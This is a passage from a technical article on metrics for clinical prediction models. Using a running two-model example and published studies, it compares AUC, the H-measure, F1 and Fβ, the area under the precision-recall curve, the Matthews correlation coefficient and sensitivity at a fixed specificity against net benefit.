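| A, high | 300 | 8,550 | 950 | 300 × 9,025 = 2,707,500 |
| A, middle | 100 | 6,650 | 1,900 | 100 × 7,600 = 760,000 |
| A, low | 100 | 0 | 6,650 | 100 × 3,325 = 332,500 |
| B, high | 450 | 6,650 | 2,850 | 450 × 8,075 = 3,633,750 |
| B, low | 50 | 0 | 6,650 | 50 × 3,325 = 166,250 |

Each model wins 3,800,000 pairs, or 80%.

AUC is also the average sensitivity over all false alarm rates from 0 to 100%, with each rate weighted equally. Model A's sensitivity averages 30% at false alarm rates up to 10%, 70% between 10% and 30%, and 90% above that. Its AUC is the average of these values weighted by the width of each range, which is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.80. Model B's sensitivity averages 45% at false alarm rates up to 30% and 95% above that, so its AUC is also 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.80.

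In the second calculation, false alarm rates above 30% make up 70% of the weight in the AUC, although in the running example they mean more than 2,850 false alarms. For a hospital that would never accept that many, the AUC depends mostly on thresholds it would not use.

### When ROC curves cross

Models A and B both have an AUC of 0.80, but their ROC curves cross at 75% specificity. Model A has higher sensitivity above that point, and model B has higher sensitivity below it. The area between the curves is 0.0375 on each side, so the two differences cancel out in the AUC.

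The model with the higher AUC can also be the worse one. If 25 of the patients with the outcome moved from model A's middle group to its high group, A's AUC would rise to 0.81, above B's. But model B would still be better for every r between 15.2 and 133.

Hand expects curves to cross often because developers usually compare models that perform similarly, and one such model is unlikely to have the higher sensitivity at every specificity. As evidence, Hand cites a 1998 study by Provost, Fawcett and Kohavi, who compared several classifiers on ten public datasets. A single classifier matched or beat the others along the whole curve on only one dataset.

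Sometimes part of the curve covers a range with no data. Halligan, Altman and Mallett (2015), in *Disadvantages of using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, describe a study in which radiologists looked for polyps on colon scans and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The readers raised few false alarms; without computer assistance, the median reader gave a false-positive score to 2 of the 107 patients. All the observed points therefore lay near the left edge of the graph, and software had to extrapolate the rest of the curve. Most of the area came from the extrapolated part, and its size depended on the fitting method. Halligan and colleagues consider AUC most useful early in a test's development, before anyone knows the clinical setting, and prefer net benefit afterwards.

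### Two tests with an AUC of 0.725

Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, compare two hypothetical yes-or-no tests for the spread of cancer to nearby lymph nodes, at a prevalence of 20%. Removing the nodes is fairly harmless, but if surgeons miss the spread, the cancer returns.

| Strategy | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC | Accuracy | Net benefit, t = 5% | t = 10% | t = 20% |
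|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific test | 50% | 95% | 0.725 | 86% | 0.098 | 0.096 | 0.090 |
| Sensitive test | 95% | 50% | 0.725 | 59% | 0.169 | 0.146 | 0.090 |
| Treat everyone | 100% | 0% | 0.5 | 20% | 0.158 | 0.111 | 0 |
| Treat nobody | 0% | 100% | 0.5 | 80% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 5%, where a miss is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, the sensitive test is much better, and the specific test is worse than treating everyone. Yet the specific test has higher accuracy, because 80% of patients do not have the event. It also has a better Brier score, the measure the article mainly criticises.

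The two tests have equal net benefit at 20% because that threshold equals the prevalence. For a yes-or-no test, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, also called balanced accuracy. Comparing such tests by AUC therefore implies a cost ratio of (1 − prevalence)/prevalence, which is 4 here. Two tests with equal AUCs are equally useful at that ratio. The more sensitive test is better if r is higher, and the more specific one is better if r is lower.

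When most patients have the event, accuracy can instead wrongly favor the more sensitive test. Assel and colleagues also consider a prevalence of 70% and a treatment so harmful that the risk threshold for giving it is 80%. A test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity is then more accurate than one with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity (87% against 83%). But its net benefit is lower (0.39 against 0.44), because a false alarm is four times as harmful as a miss. Both tests have an AUC of 0.85.

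The comparison also includes a well-calibrated prediction model with an AUC of 0.75 at the original prevalence of 20%. Although its AUC is higher than the sensitive test's, its net benefit is lower at all three thresholds (0.160, 0.124 and 0.072). At a sensitivity of 95%, the model would have a specificity of about 25%, half that of the test.

### Miscalibration

AUC does not change when miscalibration leaves patients in the same order, so it stayed at 0.80 when model B's risks were all ten times too low. Assel and colleagues show the effect of smaller errors by taking the model with an AUC of 0.75 and multiplying or dividing every patient's predicted odds of the event by a constant. All four versions therefore have the same AUC.

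| Version | Odds | Net benefit, t = 5% | t = 10% | t = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | unchanged | 0.160 | 0.124 | 0.072 |
| Overestimates risk | × 2.7 | 0.158 | 0.116 | 0.042 |
| Underestimates risk | ÷ 2.7 | 0.148 | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| Severely underestimates risk | ÷ 7.4 | 0.092 | 0.037 | 0.008 |

The last version gives a patient whose true risk is 20% a predicted risk of 3.3%, which is below all three thresholds. At thresholds of 5% and 10%, both versions that underestimate risk do worse than treating everyone. Overestimating risk is safer than underestimating it when a miss is worse than a false alarm. At the 5% threshold, overestimating does almost no harm, because most patients have a true risk above that anyway.

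### Hand's objection and the H-measure

Hand's main criticism of AUC applies even to perfectly calibrated models. If the cost ratio r is not yet known, one way to evaluate a model is to use the best threshold for each possible r and average the resulting losses, giving more weight to the more likely values of r. To put the losses on one scale, we can assign a loss of t to a false alarm and 1 − t to a miss.

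Hand proved that if the weights follow the model's own distribution of predicted risks, the average loss is

2 × prevalence × (1 − prevalence) × (1 − AUC)

Ranking models by AUC is therefore the same as ranking them by this average loss. But each model has a different distribution of predicted risks, so the loss is averaged with different weights for each. In the running example, the formula gives 0.019 for both models, but the implied weights on the values of r are completely different.

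| Model | Cost ratio r | Implied weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.2 | 12.5% |
| A | 19 | 20% |
| A | 66.5 | 67.5% |
| B | 6.3 | 33% |
| B | 133 | 67% |

Each r in the table is the ratio of the harm of a miss to the harm of a false alarm at which flagging one of the model's risk groups prevents as much harm as it causes. The weight is that group's share of all patients. Comparing the models by AUC amounts to assuming that a miss is probably 66.5 times as harmful as a false alarm under model A and 133 times as harmful under model B. But the harm of a miss depends on the disease and the treatment, not on which model the hospital chooses. Hand compares this to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres, then deciding who is taller from the numbers alone.

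Hand's alternative, the H-measure, uses the same weights for every model. The default weights followed a Beta(2,2) distribution, which is symmetric, peaks at t = 50% and gives little weight to values near 0 or 100%. H is the fraction by which a model reduces the average loss compared with a model that cannot separate the two groups at all. H can rank models differently from AUC. On a small set of bank data, the model with the lower AUC (0.567 against 0.591) had the higher H (0.038 against 0.035).

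In the running example, H is 0.057 for model A and 0.026 for model B. A scores higher because more than 98% of the default weight falls on cost ratios below 12.7, where A is better. A symmetric default makes little sense when one error is usually far worse, so *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) replaced it with a distribution that, for rare outcomes, peaks where t equals the prevalence. With a prevalence of 5%, the peak is at an r of 19. But the new distribution is so wide that about 88% of its weight still lies below 12.7, and A still scores higher, at 0.147 to B's 0.103. A hospital with an r of 50 would choose the wrong model with either default. It would have to choose its own distribution, as Hand recommends for researchers who know something about the costs.

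### A defence of AUC

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reject Hand's assumption that users always find the best threshold for their costs. Many users know nothing about ROC curves, and the best threshold for one set of patients may not be the best for the next. Flach and colleagues instead pick a patient at random, use that patient's score as the threshold whatever the costs are, and give equal weight to every t from 0 to 1. If the two harms add up to 2, which puts the loss on the same scale as an error rate, the expected loss is

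2 × prevalence × (1 − prevalence) × (1 − AUC) + [prevalence² + (1 − prevalence)²]/2

The weights on costs are now the same for every model, and a higher AUC always means a lower loss. The second term is the loss that comes from choosing thresholds at random. In the running example, the expected loss is 0.47 for both models, and a perfect ranking would reduce it only to 0.45.

Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021), in *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance*, agree that this result is correct but doubt that it describes a real user. They argue that if the threshold is unrelated to the costs, it would be better to choose the single threshold that suits the average cost. Treating every patient's rank as an equally likely threshold is also a strong assumption. For a disease that affects about 1 person in 2 million, they note, nobody would want to flag 90% of the population. Weighting every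 t equally is no more realistic in medicine, since half the weight goes to cost ratios below 1, where a false alarm is worse than a miss.

The defence of AUC therefore works for users who ignore costs, but Hand's objection holds for anyone who sets the threshold according to costs, as in decision curve analysis. Both sides agree that AUC is a coherent measure of how well a model ranks patients.

They also agree that H is partly arbitrary. Flach and colleagues show that it is a version of the area under the cost curve, and they see no more reason to use a Beta distribution than equal weights. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) recommend first working out how users will set the threshold, given what they will know about costs and prevalence, and then comparing models by their expected loss when the threshold is set that way.

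AUC has a more natural use where capacity is limited. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013, *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate measure...*) consider a screening programme that can investigate only a certain share of people. Each model must then flag the same number of patients, so the threshold has to differ between models. If every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely, the average sensitivity is prevalence/2 + (1 − prevalence) × AUC, or 78.5% for both models in the running example. But a clinic usually has some idea of its capacity. With room for 1,250 patients, model A would catch 300 of those with the outcome and model B about 170. With room for 3,300, A would catch about 401 and B 450.

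Other averages can also rank models differently from AUC. Liu, Wei and Lehmann, in *Applicability Area*, measure the range of prevalences at which using a model is better than treating everyone or nobody, and add this up over all the model's thresholds. Of the 40 models they trained on a public diabetes dataset, the best by their measure ranked 23rd by AUC. In simulations with cost ratios from 1 to 10, the two measures agreed less as the costs became more unequal. However, their measure weights every prevalence equally, including many that a given hospital will never have.

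### The dispute over rare outcomes

Many researchers think AUC makes models look too good when the outcome is rare. For example, *PHO-Agents*, an article on predicting outcomes such as death and acute kidney injury, states that AUC "can be overly optimistic for heavily imbalanced datasets". *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) gives the usual explanation, which is that the false alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of patients without the outcome. When there are very many such patients, a low rate can still mean a large number of false alarms.

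When prevalence fell from 5% to 1% in the running example, the positive predictive value of model A's high group fell from 24% to 6%, but the AUC stayed at 0.80. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* compares simulated classifiers on balanced and imbalanced data, and recommends plotting positive predictive value against sensitivity instead of using the ROC plot.

*Beyond Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve* describes a model for predicting which of more than 17,000 patients in hospital with COVID-19 would need dialysis. It had an AUC of 0.928 but a sensitivity of only 37%, so it missed nearly two thirds of the patients who needed dialysis. A reader who saw only the AUC would not know about this failure, which is serious for a hospital that has to transfer such patients elsewhere. But the 37% applies to a single threshold, which was a poor choice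 if misses matter most. The model ranked patients well. Its AUC means that sensitivity averages 93% over all false alarm rates, so a lower threshold would catch many more of the patients who needed dialysis but also raise more false alarms.

Defenders of AUC make a similar distinction. In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) used simulations and a real case to argue that critics misinterpret the difference between the two kinds of plot. Van Calster and colleagues write that there are "no grounds to call AUROC misleading" (AUROC is another name for AUC). They say it measures discrimination, which is separate from the costs of errors and the rarity of the outcome. They accept that AUC is not enough on its own, and add that no value is high enough to prove a model useful, whether the outcome is rare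 or common.

AUC measures what its defenders say it does, but its critics are right that many studies use it to support claims about usefulness, which also depends on prevalence. At r = 50, the same fall in prevalence from 5% to 1% makes model A a better choice than model B without changing either model's AUC.

AUC's insensitivity to prevalence can also be an advantage. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* covers several complications and uses AUC because its values are comparable between common and rare ones. It also reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which does depend on prevalence, to show whether the patients with the highest predicted risks go on to have the complication. However, *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on detecting early cancerous changes in the oesophagus, notes that neither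 measure by itself reflects the workload that false alarms create.

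## F1 and the precision-recall measures

Machine learning researchers call positive predictive value "precision" and sensitivity "recall". F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × positive predictive value × sensitivity / (positive predictive value + sensitivity)

A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of two numbers, so F1 is high only when sensitivity and positive predictive value are both high. Flagging everyone in the running example gives a sensitivity of 100% and a positive predictive value of 5%. Their ordinary average is 52.5%, but F1 is 9.5%.

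The measure was rare in medicine until recently. Assel and Vickers (2025), in *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, found fewer than 100 PubMed records from 2013 that mentioned it and nearly 3,000 from 2023.

### Why researchers choose F1

In the running example, a model that flags nobody is 95% accurate because nearly all the patients are true negatives. F1 ignores true negatives, so a model that finds no cases scores zero. In *A Unified Framework for Statistical Inference and Power Analysis*, Hsu, Liu and Shyr (2026) give the example of prenatal screening for trisomy (an extra chromosome). Nearly all the pregnancies were unaffected, so standard screening had high accuracy and a high AUC despite poor sensitivity. The authors prefer F1 because low sensitivity or low positive predictive value reduces it directly.

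*A Machine Learning Framework for Preeclampsia Prediction at Isidro Ayora Hospital, Ecuador* uses F1 as its main criterion for selecting a model because F1 balances precision and recall when one class is much larger than the other. *Machine learning to predict osteoradionecrosis in head and neck cancer*, which predicts bone death after radiotherapy, prioritizes sensitivity (recall) because missed cases are the main concern, and reports F1 as a check on false alarms.

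Qian, Luo and colleagues (2026) made F1 their primary metric in *Machine Learning–Based Multidimensional Oximetry for Obstructive Sleep Apnea Screening* because it "directly captures misclassification costs for minority samples". But people with sleep apnoea were the majority in their data, about 57% of the development group and 83% of the external validation group. If apnoea is the positive class, classifying all 446 people in the validation group as having it would give an F1 of 0.91.

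In *Trajectory-Aware Clinical Risk Prediction via Severity-Grounded Knowledge Graphs and Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Jeon, Ko and colleagues (2026) write that "sensitivity is the most important metric" because a missed death or readmission can have critical consequences. However, their headline results are for macro F1, which averages the F1 for patients with the outcome and the F1 for patients without it. Macro F1 therefore gives credit for easy negatives, which F1 for the outcome alone ignores. One of the older models in their comparison caught only 5% of the patients who died, yet its macro F1 was 0.52. Calculated from its sensitivity and specificity, its F1 was about 0.09 for deaths and 0.94 for survivors. In the running example, flagging nobody gives a macro F1 of 0.49, and flagging everyone gives 0.05.

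### F1 from the four cells

In terms of the four cells, the harmonic mean becomes

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

For model A at 90% specificity, this is 600/(600 + 950 + 200) = 0.34.

| Strategy | Caught | False alarms | Missed | F1 | Net benefit at r = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, 90% specificity | 300 | 950 | 200 | 0.34 | 0.028 |
| Model B, 70% specificity | 450 | 2,850 | 50 | 0.24 | 0.039 |
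| Model A, 70% specificity | 400 | 2,850 | 100 | 0.21 | 0.034 |
| Model B, 90% specificity | 150 | 950 | 350 | 0.19 | 0.013 |
| Flag everyone | 500 | 9,500 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.031 |
| Flag nobody | 0 | 0 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

F1 is highest for model A at 90% specificity, which misses four times as many patients as model B at 70% specificity. A hospital that switched to F1 because misses are harmful would therefore end up with the stricter limit on false alarms.

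F1's implied cost ratio depends on the true positives in its formula, as well as on the equal weight it gives false alarms and misses. If the ratio r were 1, the best strategy would be to flag nobody, which has the lowest F1 in the table. We can calculate the actual ratio from the threshold that maximises F1.

### Half the maximum F1

*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that if a model is calibrated, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the maximum F1. This is because the denominator of F1, 2TP + FP + FN, equals the number of flagged patients plus the number of patients with the outcome. Flagging one more patient with risk p therefore adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, 2p to the numerator, 2TP. This raises F1 only if 2p is greater than the current F1, which means p must be above F1/2.

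Model A's maximum F1 is 0.343, so its threshold is 17.1%. The high group, at 24%, is above it and the middle group, at 5%, is below. A threshold of 17.1% corresponds to a cost ratio of 4.8, which nobody chose. In general,

r = 2/F1 − 1

Whichever option has the highest F1 also has the highest net benefit at this value of r. F1 thus does imply a cost ratio, but the ratio comes out of the results when it should have gone into them. It differs between models and changes with prevalence, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same:

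| Prevalence | Model | Maximum F1 | Threshold | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | A | 0.60 | 30% | 2.3 |
| 20% | B | 0.58 | 29% | 2.4 |
| 5% | A | 0.34 | 17% | 4.8 |
| 5% | B | 0.24 | 12% | 7.4 |
| 1% | A | 0.10 | 5.2% | 18 |
| 1% | B | 0.06 | 2.8% | 34 |

Improving a model lowers the implied r. A perfect model has an F1 of 1, which gives a threshold of 50% and an implied r of 1. Lipton and colleagues show that if a model gives every patient the same risk, flagging everyone maximises F1, however rare the outcome. The implied r is then 1/prevalence, which is 20 in the running example. No calibrated model can have a higher implied r, because any model can be set to flag everyone. If the actual r is 50, maximising F1 therefore sets the threshold too high for every calibrated model at this prevalence.

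The threshold also depends on who else is in the data. Lipton and colleagues describe a case with a probability of 10%. Maximising F1 requires classifying it as positive if it has the highest probability in its batch. In a large batch where all the others have a probability of 50%, the maximum F1 is about 2/3 and the threshold about 33%, so the same case should be classified as negative. In a hospital, a patient's treatment would then depend on how ill the other patients were, even with unlimited staff.

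*An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) derives the same result with calculus. It also analyses a measure equal to half the product of positive predictive value and sensitivity. The best threshold for this measure is half the positive predictive value, so it also implies a cost ratio that depends on the model. For model A, the threshold is 12%, which gives an r of 7.3.

The dialysis model in *Beyond Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve* had a sensitivity of 37% and an F1 of 0.439 at a cut-off of 50%. Of the five cut-offs studied, the 20% cut-off had the highest F1, 0.547, with a sensitivity of 70%. Lowering the cut-off to 10% raised sensitivity to 84% but reduced F1 slightly, to 0.542. Among the study's 17,018 patients, this change would catch about 220 more who needed dialysis and raise about 650 more false alarms, or three for each extra patient caught.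 F1 fell because an F1 of 0.547 corresponds to an r of only 2.7. The lower cut-off is better for any hospital that considers a missed dialysis patient more than three times as harmful as a false alarm.

### Four tests for a cancer

In a December 2025 paper in *Diagnostic and Prognostic Research*, Assel and Vickers compared F1 with net benefit in a hypothetical decision about biopsies. The cancer can become incurable if it is not found in time, so most doctors would do a biopsy at a risk of 5% to 10%, which means accepting 10 to 20 biopsies to find one cancer. The prevalence is 20%, and the doctors have four yes-or-no tests to choose from.

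| Strategy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Biopsies per 10,000 | Cancers found | F1 | Net benefit, t = 5% | t = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific test | 60% | 90% | 2,000 | 1,200 | 60% | 0.116 | 0.111 |
| Sensitive test | 90% | 60% | 5,000 | 1,800 | 51% | 0.163 | 0.144 |
| Highly sensitive test | 95% | 50% | 5,900 | 1,900 | 48% | 0.169 | 0.146 |
| Extremely sensitive test | 99% | 47% | 6,220 | 1,980 | 48% | 0.176 | 0.151 |
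| Biopsy everyone | 100% | 0% | 10,000 | 2,000 | 33% | 0.158 | 0.111 |

The extremely sensitive test has the highest net benefit at both thresholds, and the specific test has the lowest. The biopsy counts confirm this order. Moving from the sensitive to the highly sensitive test requires 900 more biopsies to find 100 more cancers, or 9 biopsies per extra cancer, which is within the limit of 10. Moving from the highly sensitive to the extremely sensitive test requires only 4 biopsies per extra cancer.

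The specific test has the highest F1 of the four, although it misses 800 of the 2,000 cancers. At a threshold of 5%, doctors would do better to biopsy everyone than to use this test. The two most sensitive tests tie for the lowest F1.

Assel and Vickers invented their four tests to find cases where F1 fails, so the tests cannot show how often it fails in practice. But the formula for the implied cost ratio, r, explains why F1 fails here. The specific test's F1 of 60% corresponds to an r of 2.3, while the doctors' thresholds correspond to 9 to 19.

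Which test is best depends on the cancer's prevalence. At a threshold of 10%, net benefit is highest for the extremely sensitive test when the prevalence is 20%, for the sensitive test when it is 12.5%, and for the specific test when it is 9%. F1 is highest for the specific test at all three prevalences. It therefore agrees with net benefit only at 9%, where the prevalence is below the threshold and doctors would not normally biopsy anyone without further evidence.

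### Why no value of β works everywhere

Defenders of F scores can reply that F1 is only one of a family. Fβ has a parameter, β, that gives more weight to sensitivity when it is above 1 and more to positive predictive value when it is below 1:

Fβ = (1 + β²)TP / [(1 + β²)TP + β²FN + FP]

*Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* recommends F2 when a missed diagnosis is much worse than a false alarm. In its tests on medical datasets, F1 averaged 0.9526 and F2 averaged 0.9498. A difference this small is normal when sensitivity and positive predictive value are nearly equal, because every Fβ then has nearly the same value.

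In practice few researchers change β. Assel and Vickers found 13,531 PubMed records for "F1 score", 88 for "F2 score" and 2 for "F3 score". They then tested whether a better choice of β would have ranked the tests in their example correctly. At a prevalence of 20%, the extremely sensitive test scores higher than the sensitive one only when β is above 1.9, and the highly sensitive test does so only when β is above 2.4. F2 therefore correctly ranks the extremely sensitive test first but wrongly puts the sensitive test ahead of the highly sensitive one.

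F3 ranks the tests correctly at a prevalence of 20%, but not at other prevalences. At 12.5%, a β of 3 is too high for doctors with a threshold of 10%, and F3 wrongly favours the extremely sensitive test, which would take 11 more biopsies for each extra cancer found. At 9%, a β of 3 is too low for doctors with a threshold of 5%, and F3 wrongly favours the sensitive test.

The argument about flagging one more patient explains the problem. For Fβ, the best threshold of a calibrated model is the maximum Fβ divided by 1 + β², so

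r = (1 + β²)/Fβ − 1

The formula for Fβ gives a miss β² times the weight of a false alarm, but the r implied by Fβ equals β² only for a perfect model and is higher for any other. Setting β = 7 therefore does not generally match an r of 50. In the running example, F7 correctly favours model B at 70% specificity. If the prevalence fell to 1% and the ROC curves stayed the same, F7 would still favour model B, although model A at 90% specificity would now have the higher net benefit. To find a β that matches its r, a hospital has to know the prevalence and the model's performance, and with those it can calculate net benefit directly.

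Assel and Vickers add that doctors can usually say at what risk they would do a biopsy, but would struggle to say whether sensitivity matters two or three times as much as positive predictive value. An F2 of 69% has no clear meaning in terms of patients. F scores also can't show that a test is not worth using. Suppose a cancer affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test for it has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Fewer than 1% of people with a positive result have the cancer, so a doctor who would do a biopsy only at a risk of 5% or more should ignore the test. The test's F1 is very low, but it is still higher than the F1 for flagging nobody, which is zero.

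### The area under the precision-recall curve

The precision-recall curve plots positive predictive value against sensitivity at every threshold. Like AUC, the area under this curve (AUPRC) does not require a choice of threshold. Researchers often estimate it by average precision, which is the sum of the positive predictive values at each threshold, each weighted by the sensitivity gained there. For model A this is 0.6 × 24% + 0.2 × 12.3% + 0.2 × 5% = 0.18, and for model B it is 0.9 × 13.6% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.13. Average precision is therefore higher for model A, although both models have an AUC of 0.80.

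*Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026) defends average precision for detecting a rare heart condition on electrocardiograms, where negatives outnumber positives 471 to 1. Average precision is the more demanding metric at that ratio, and it reflects the top of the ranked list, where, according to the study, a screening tool would operate. The study also notes that average precision cannot be compared between datasets with different prevalences. In the running example, model A's value would fall from 0.18 to 0.04 if the prevalence fell from 5% to 1%.

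McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the common belief that AUPRC is better whenever the outcome is rare. They prove two formulas, in which the average runs over the scores of the patients with the outcome, each used as a threshold:

AUC = 1 − average(false alarm rate)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − prevalence) × average(false alarm rate / share of patients flagged)

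The only difference that depends on the model is that AUPRC divides the false alarm rate by the share of patients flagged. When model A flags only its high group, which is 12.5% of patients, the false alarm rate gets eight times the weight it has when A flags everyone. AUPRC is therefore most sensitive to errors among the patients with the highest scores.

McDermott and colleagues consider two patients next to each other in the ranking, where the one without the outcome has the higher score. Swapping them raises AUC by the same amount wherever they are in the ranking, but raises AUPRC more if they are near the top. When a miss is much worse than a false alarm, the threshold is low, so a hospital would flag both patients near the top anyway. The errors that matter are further down, around the threshold. McDermott and colleagues therefore recommend AUC over AUPRC for early cancer screening.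 They recommend AUPRC where false alarms are the worse error, such as when a drug company selects a few molecules for expensive experiments.

Their argument does not show that AUC is sufficient for screening. In the running example at r = 50, AUPRC ranks the wrong model higher, but AUC does not distinguish between the two models.

AUPRC also rewards improvements most in patient groups where the outcome is more common, because those groups supply most of the high scores. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1%. At each step they tried 15 small random changes to the ranking and kept the one with the best overall result. Selecting by AUC improved performance in both groups, while selecting by AUPRC improved it in the higher-prevalence group and worsened it in the other. On four public datasets the effect was mild but grew with the difference in prevalence,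 and the results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences.

They also searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that repeated the claim about rare outcomes. Of these, 167 cited no source for it, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim. The most often cited source says that the precision-recall curve can be more informative than the ROC curve, which is a claim about the graphs, not the areas under them.

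Van Calster and colleagues object to AUPRC for different reasons. It ignores true negatives, which matter in medicine because these patients avoid an unnecessary intervention. It also mixes discrimination with an unstated judgement about the relative harm of missed outcomes and false alarms. They add that AUPRC is usually lower than AUC for rare outcomes only because the two measure different things. Average precision remains a reasonable choice for a service that can follow up only the few patients with the highest predicted risk. A hospital that knows how many patients it can follow up could simply report the positive predictive value and sensitivity when that many are flagged.

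### The Matthews correlation coefficient

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the flags and the outcomes. It is 1 for perfect classification, 0 for flags unrelated to the outcome and −1 if every flag is wrong:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

MCC's main advantage over F1 is that it uses all four cells of the confusion matrix and treats the two classes symmetrically. Swapping the labels "outcome" and "no outcome" leaves MCC the same but can change F1 greatly. This matters when F1 is high only because a model nearly always gives the same answer. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) tested whether language models could find errors in clinical text, and they were right only 50% to 60% of the time. A model that always gave the same answer could reach an F1 of about 0.68. On one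 dataset, the three models with the highest F1 scored lowest on a paired measure of correct classification, at 4.5% to 5.9%. MCC is zero by convention for a model that always gives the same answer, because the formula gives 0/0.

*An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) notes that researchers generally consider MCC more robust to imbalance than many standard metrics. But it adds that MCC's symmetry can make it harder to interpret, and its dependence on a threshold can make it unstable when one class is extremely rare.

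The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) treats the two classes symmetrically, but this does not mean it weights missed outcomes and false alarms in a suitable ratio. It is the geometric mean of (sensitivity + specificity − 1) and (positive predictive value + negative predictive value − 1) when both are positive.

| Strategy | Sensitivity + specificity − 1 | Predictive values − 1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
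| Model A, 90% specificity | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Model B, 70% specificity | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Model A, 70% specificity | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Model B, 90% specificity | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

MCC gives the same order as F1. Model B at 70% specificity is better on the first quantity, but its extra false alarms lower the second by more. Near model A's operating point at 90% specificity, catching one more patient raises MCC by as much as avoiding 6.6 false alarms. This ratio is somewhat closer to an r of 50 than F1's 4.8, but it also depends on the model and the prevalence. In Assel and Vickers' cancer example, the specific test, which misses 40% of the cancers, would have an MCC of 0.50 and the other three tests 0.40 or less, so MCC would also rank the specific test first.

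## Sensitivity at a fixed specificity: how it is computed and which error it limits

Sensitivity at a fixed specificity keeps misses and false alarms separate, whereas F1 and MCC combine them in one number at a ratio that nobody chose. The analyst decides what share of patients without the poor outcome may get a false alarm, sets each model's threshold to match, and compares the share of patients with the outcome that each model detects.

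At a specificity of 90% in the running example, model A catches 300 patients and model B catches 150. Because both models raise the same 950 false alarms, A has the lower total cost at this specificity for every value of the cost ratio r. The ratio matters only for the earlier decision to allow 950 false alarms rather than, say, 2,850.

### From scores to a sensitivity

The calculation has four steps:

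1. Sort the scores of the patients without the outcome from highest to lowest.
2. Multiply the number of these patients by one minus the required specificity and round down. The result, k, is the number of false alarms allowed.
3. Set the threshold just above the score of patient k + 1 on the list.
4. Count the patients with the outcome whose scores reach the threshold, and divide by the number of patients with the outcome.

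Suppose a small study has 20 patients without the outcome and 5 with it. The highest scores among the 20 are 62, 41, 33 and 30, and the 5 with the outcome score 71, 48, 35, 22 and 8. A specificity of 90% allows two false alarms, so the threshold goes just above 33. Three of the 5 patients with the outcome score above it, so the sensitivity is 60%. Some software instead sets the threshold at 41, the score of the second false alarm. The specificity is still 90%, but the sensitivity falls to 40% because the patient with a score of 35 is no longer flagged. In a large study with finely graded scores, the two methods give almost the same sensitivity.

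*Some proofs on ROC curves* gives the general formula. Let D(c) be the share of patients with the outcome who score c or higher, and N(c) the same share among patients without it. For a false alarm rate f, the threshold is the c at which N(c) = f, so

sensitivity at specificity 1 − f = D(N⁻¹(f))

Sensitivity at a fixed specificity is the height of the ROC curve at the corresponding false positive rate, f. Like AUC, it depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure calibration.

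The calculation also uses the outcomes of the same patients to find the threshold. A hospital has to choose its threshold before it knows the outcomes, so the specificity it gets may differ from the one in the study.

### Tied scores

Models with few distinct scores often have no threshold that gives exactly the required specificity. This happens with model B at 90% and model A at 95%. A specificity of 95% allows 475 false alarms, but flagging A's high group produces 950. An analyst can handle patients with tied scores in several ways.

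| Treatment of the tied group | Model A, 95% required | Model B, 90% required |
|---|---|---|
| Flag none of it | 0% sensitivity | 0% sensitivity |
| Flag a random part of it | 30% | 30% |
| Flag all of it | 60%, but specificity is 90% | 90%, but specificity is 70% |

Flagging the whole group breaks the limit. The running example flags a random part of the group for model B, which is a fair way to compare models, but few hospitals would choose at random among patients with the same predicted risk. If a hospital must keep to the limit and won't choose at random, model B's sensitivity at 90% specificity is zero.

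### Fixing the sensitivity instead

The reverse metric is specificity at a fixed sensitivity. The analyst sorts the scores of the patients with the outcome, sets the threshold low enough to include the required share of them, and calculates the share of patients without the outcome who score below it.

A sensitivity of 90% means catching 450 of the 500 patients with the outcome. Model A's high and middle groups contain 400 of them, so reaching 450 requires flagging half of its low group too, which adds 50 patients with the outcome and 3,325 false alarms. Model B reaches 450 with its high group alone.

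| Requirement | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity of 90% | 60% sensitivity, 200 misses | 30% sensitivity, 350 misses | A |
| Sensitivity of 90% | 35% specificity, 6,175 false alarms | 70% specificity, 2,850 false alarms | B |

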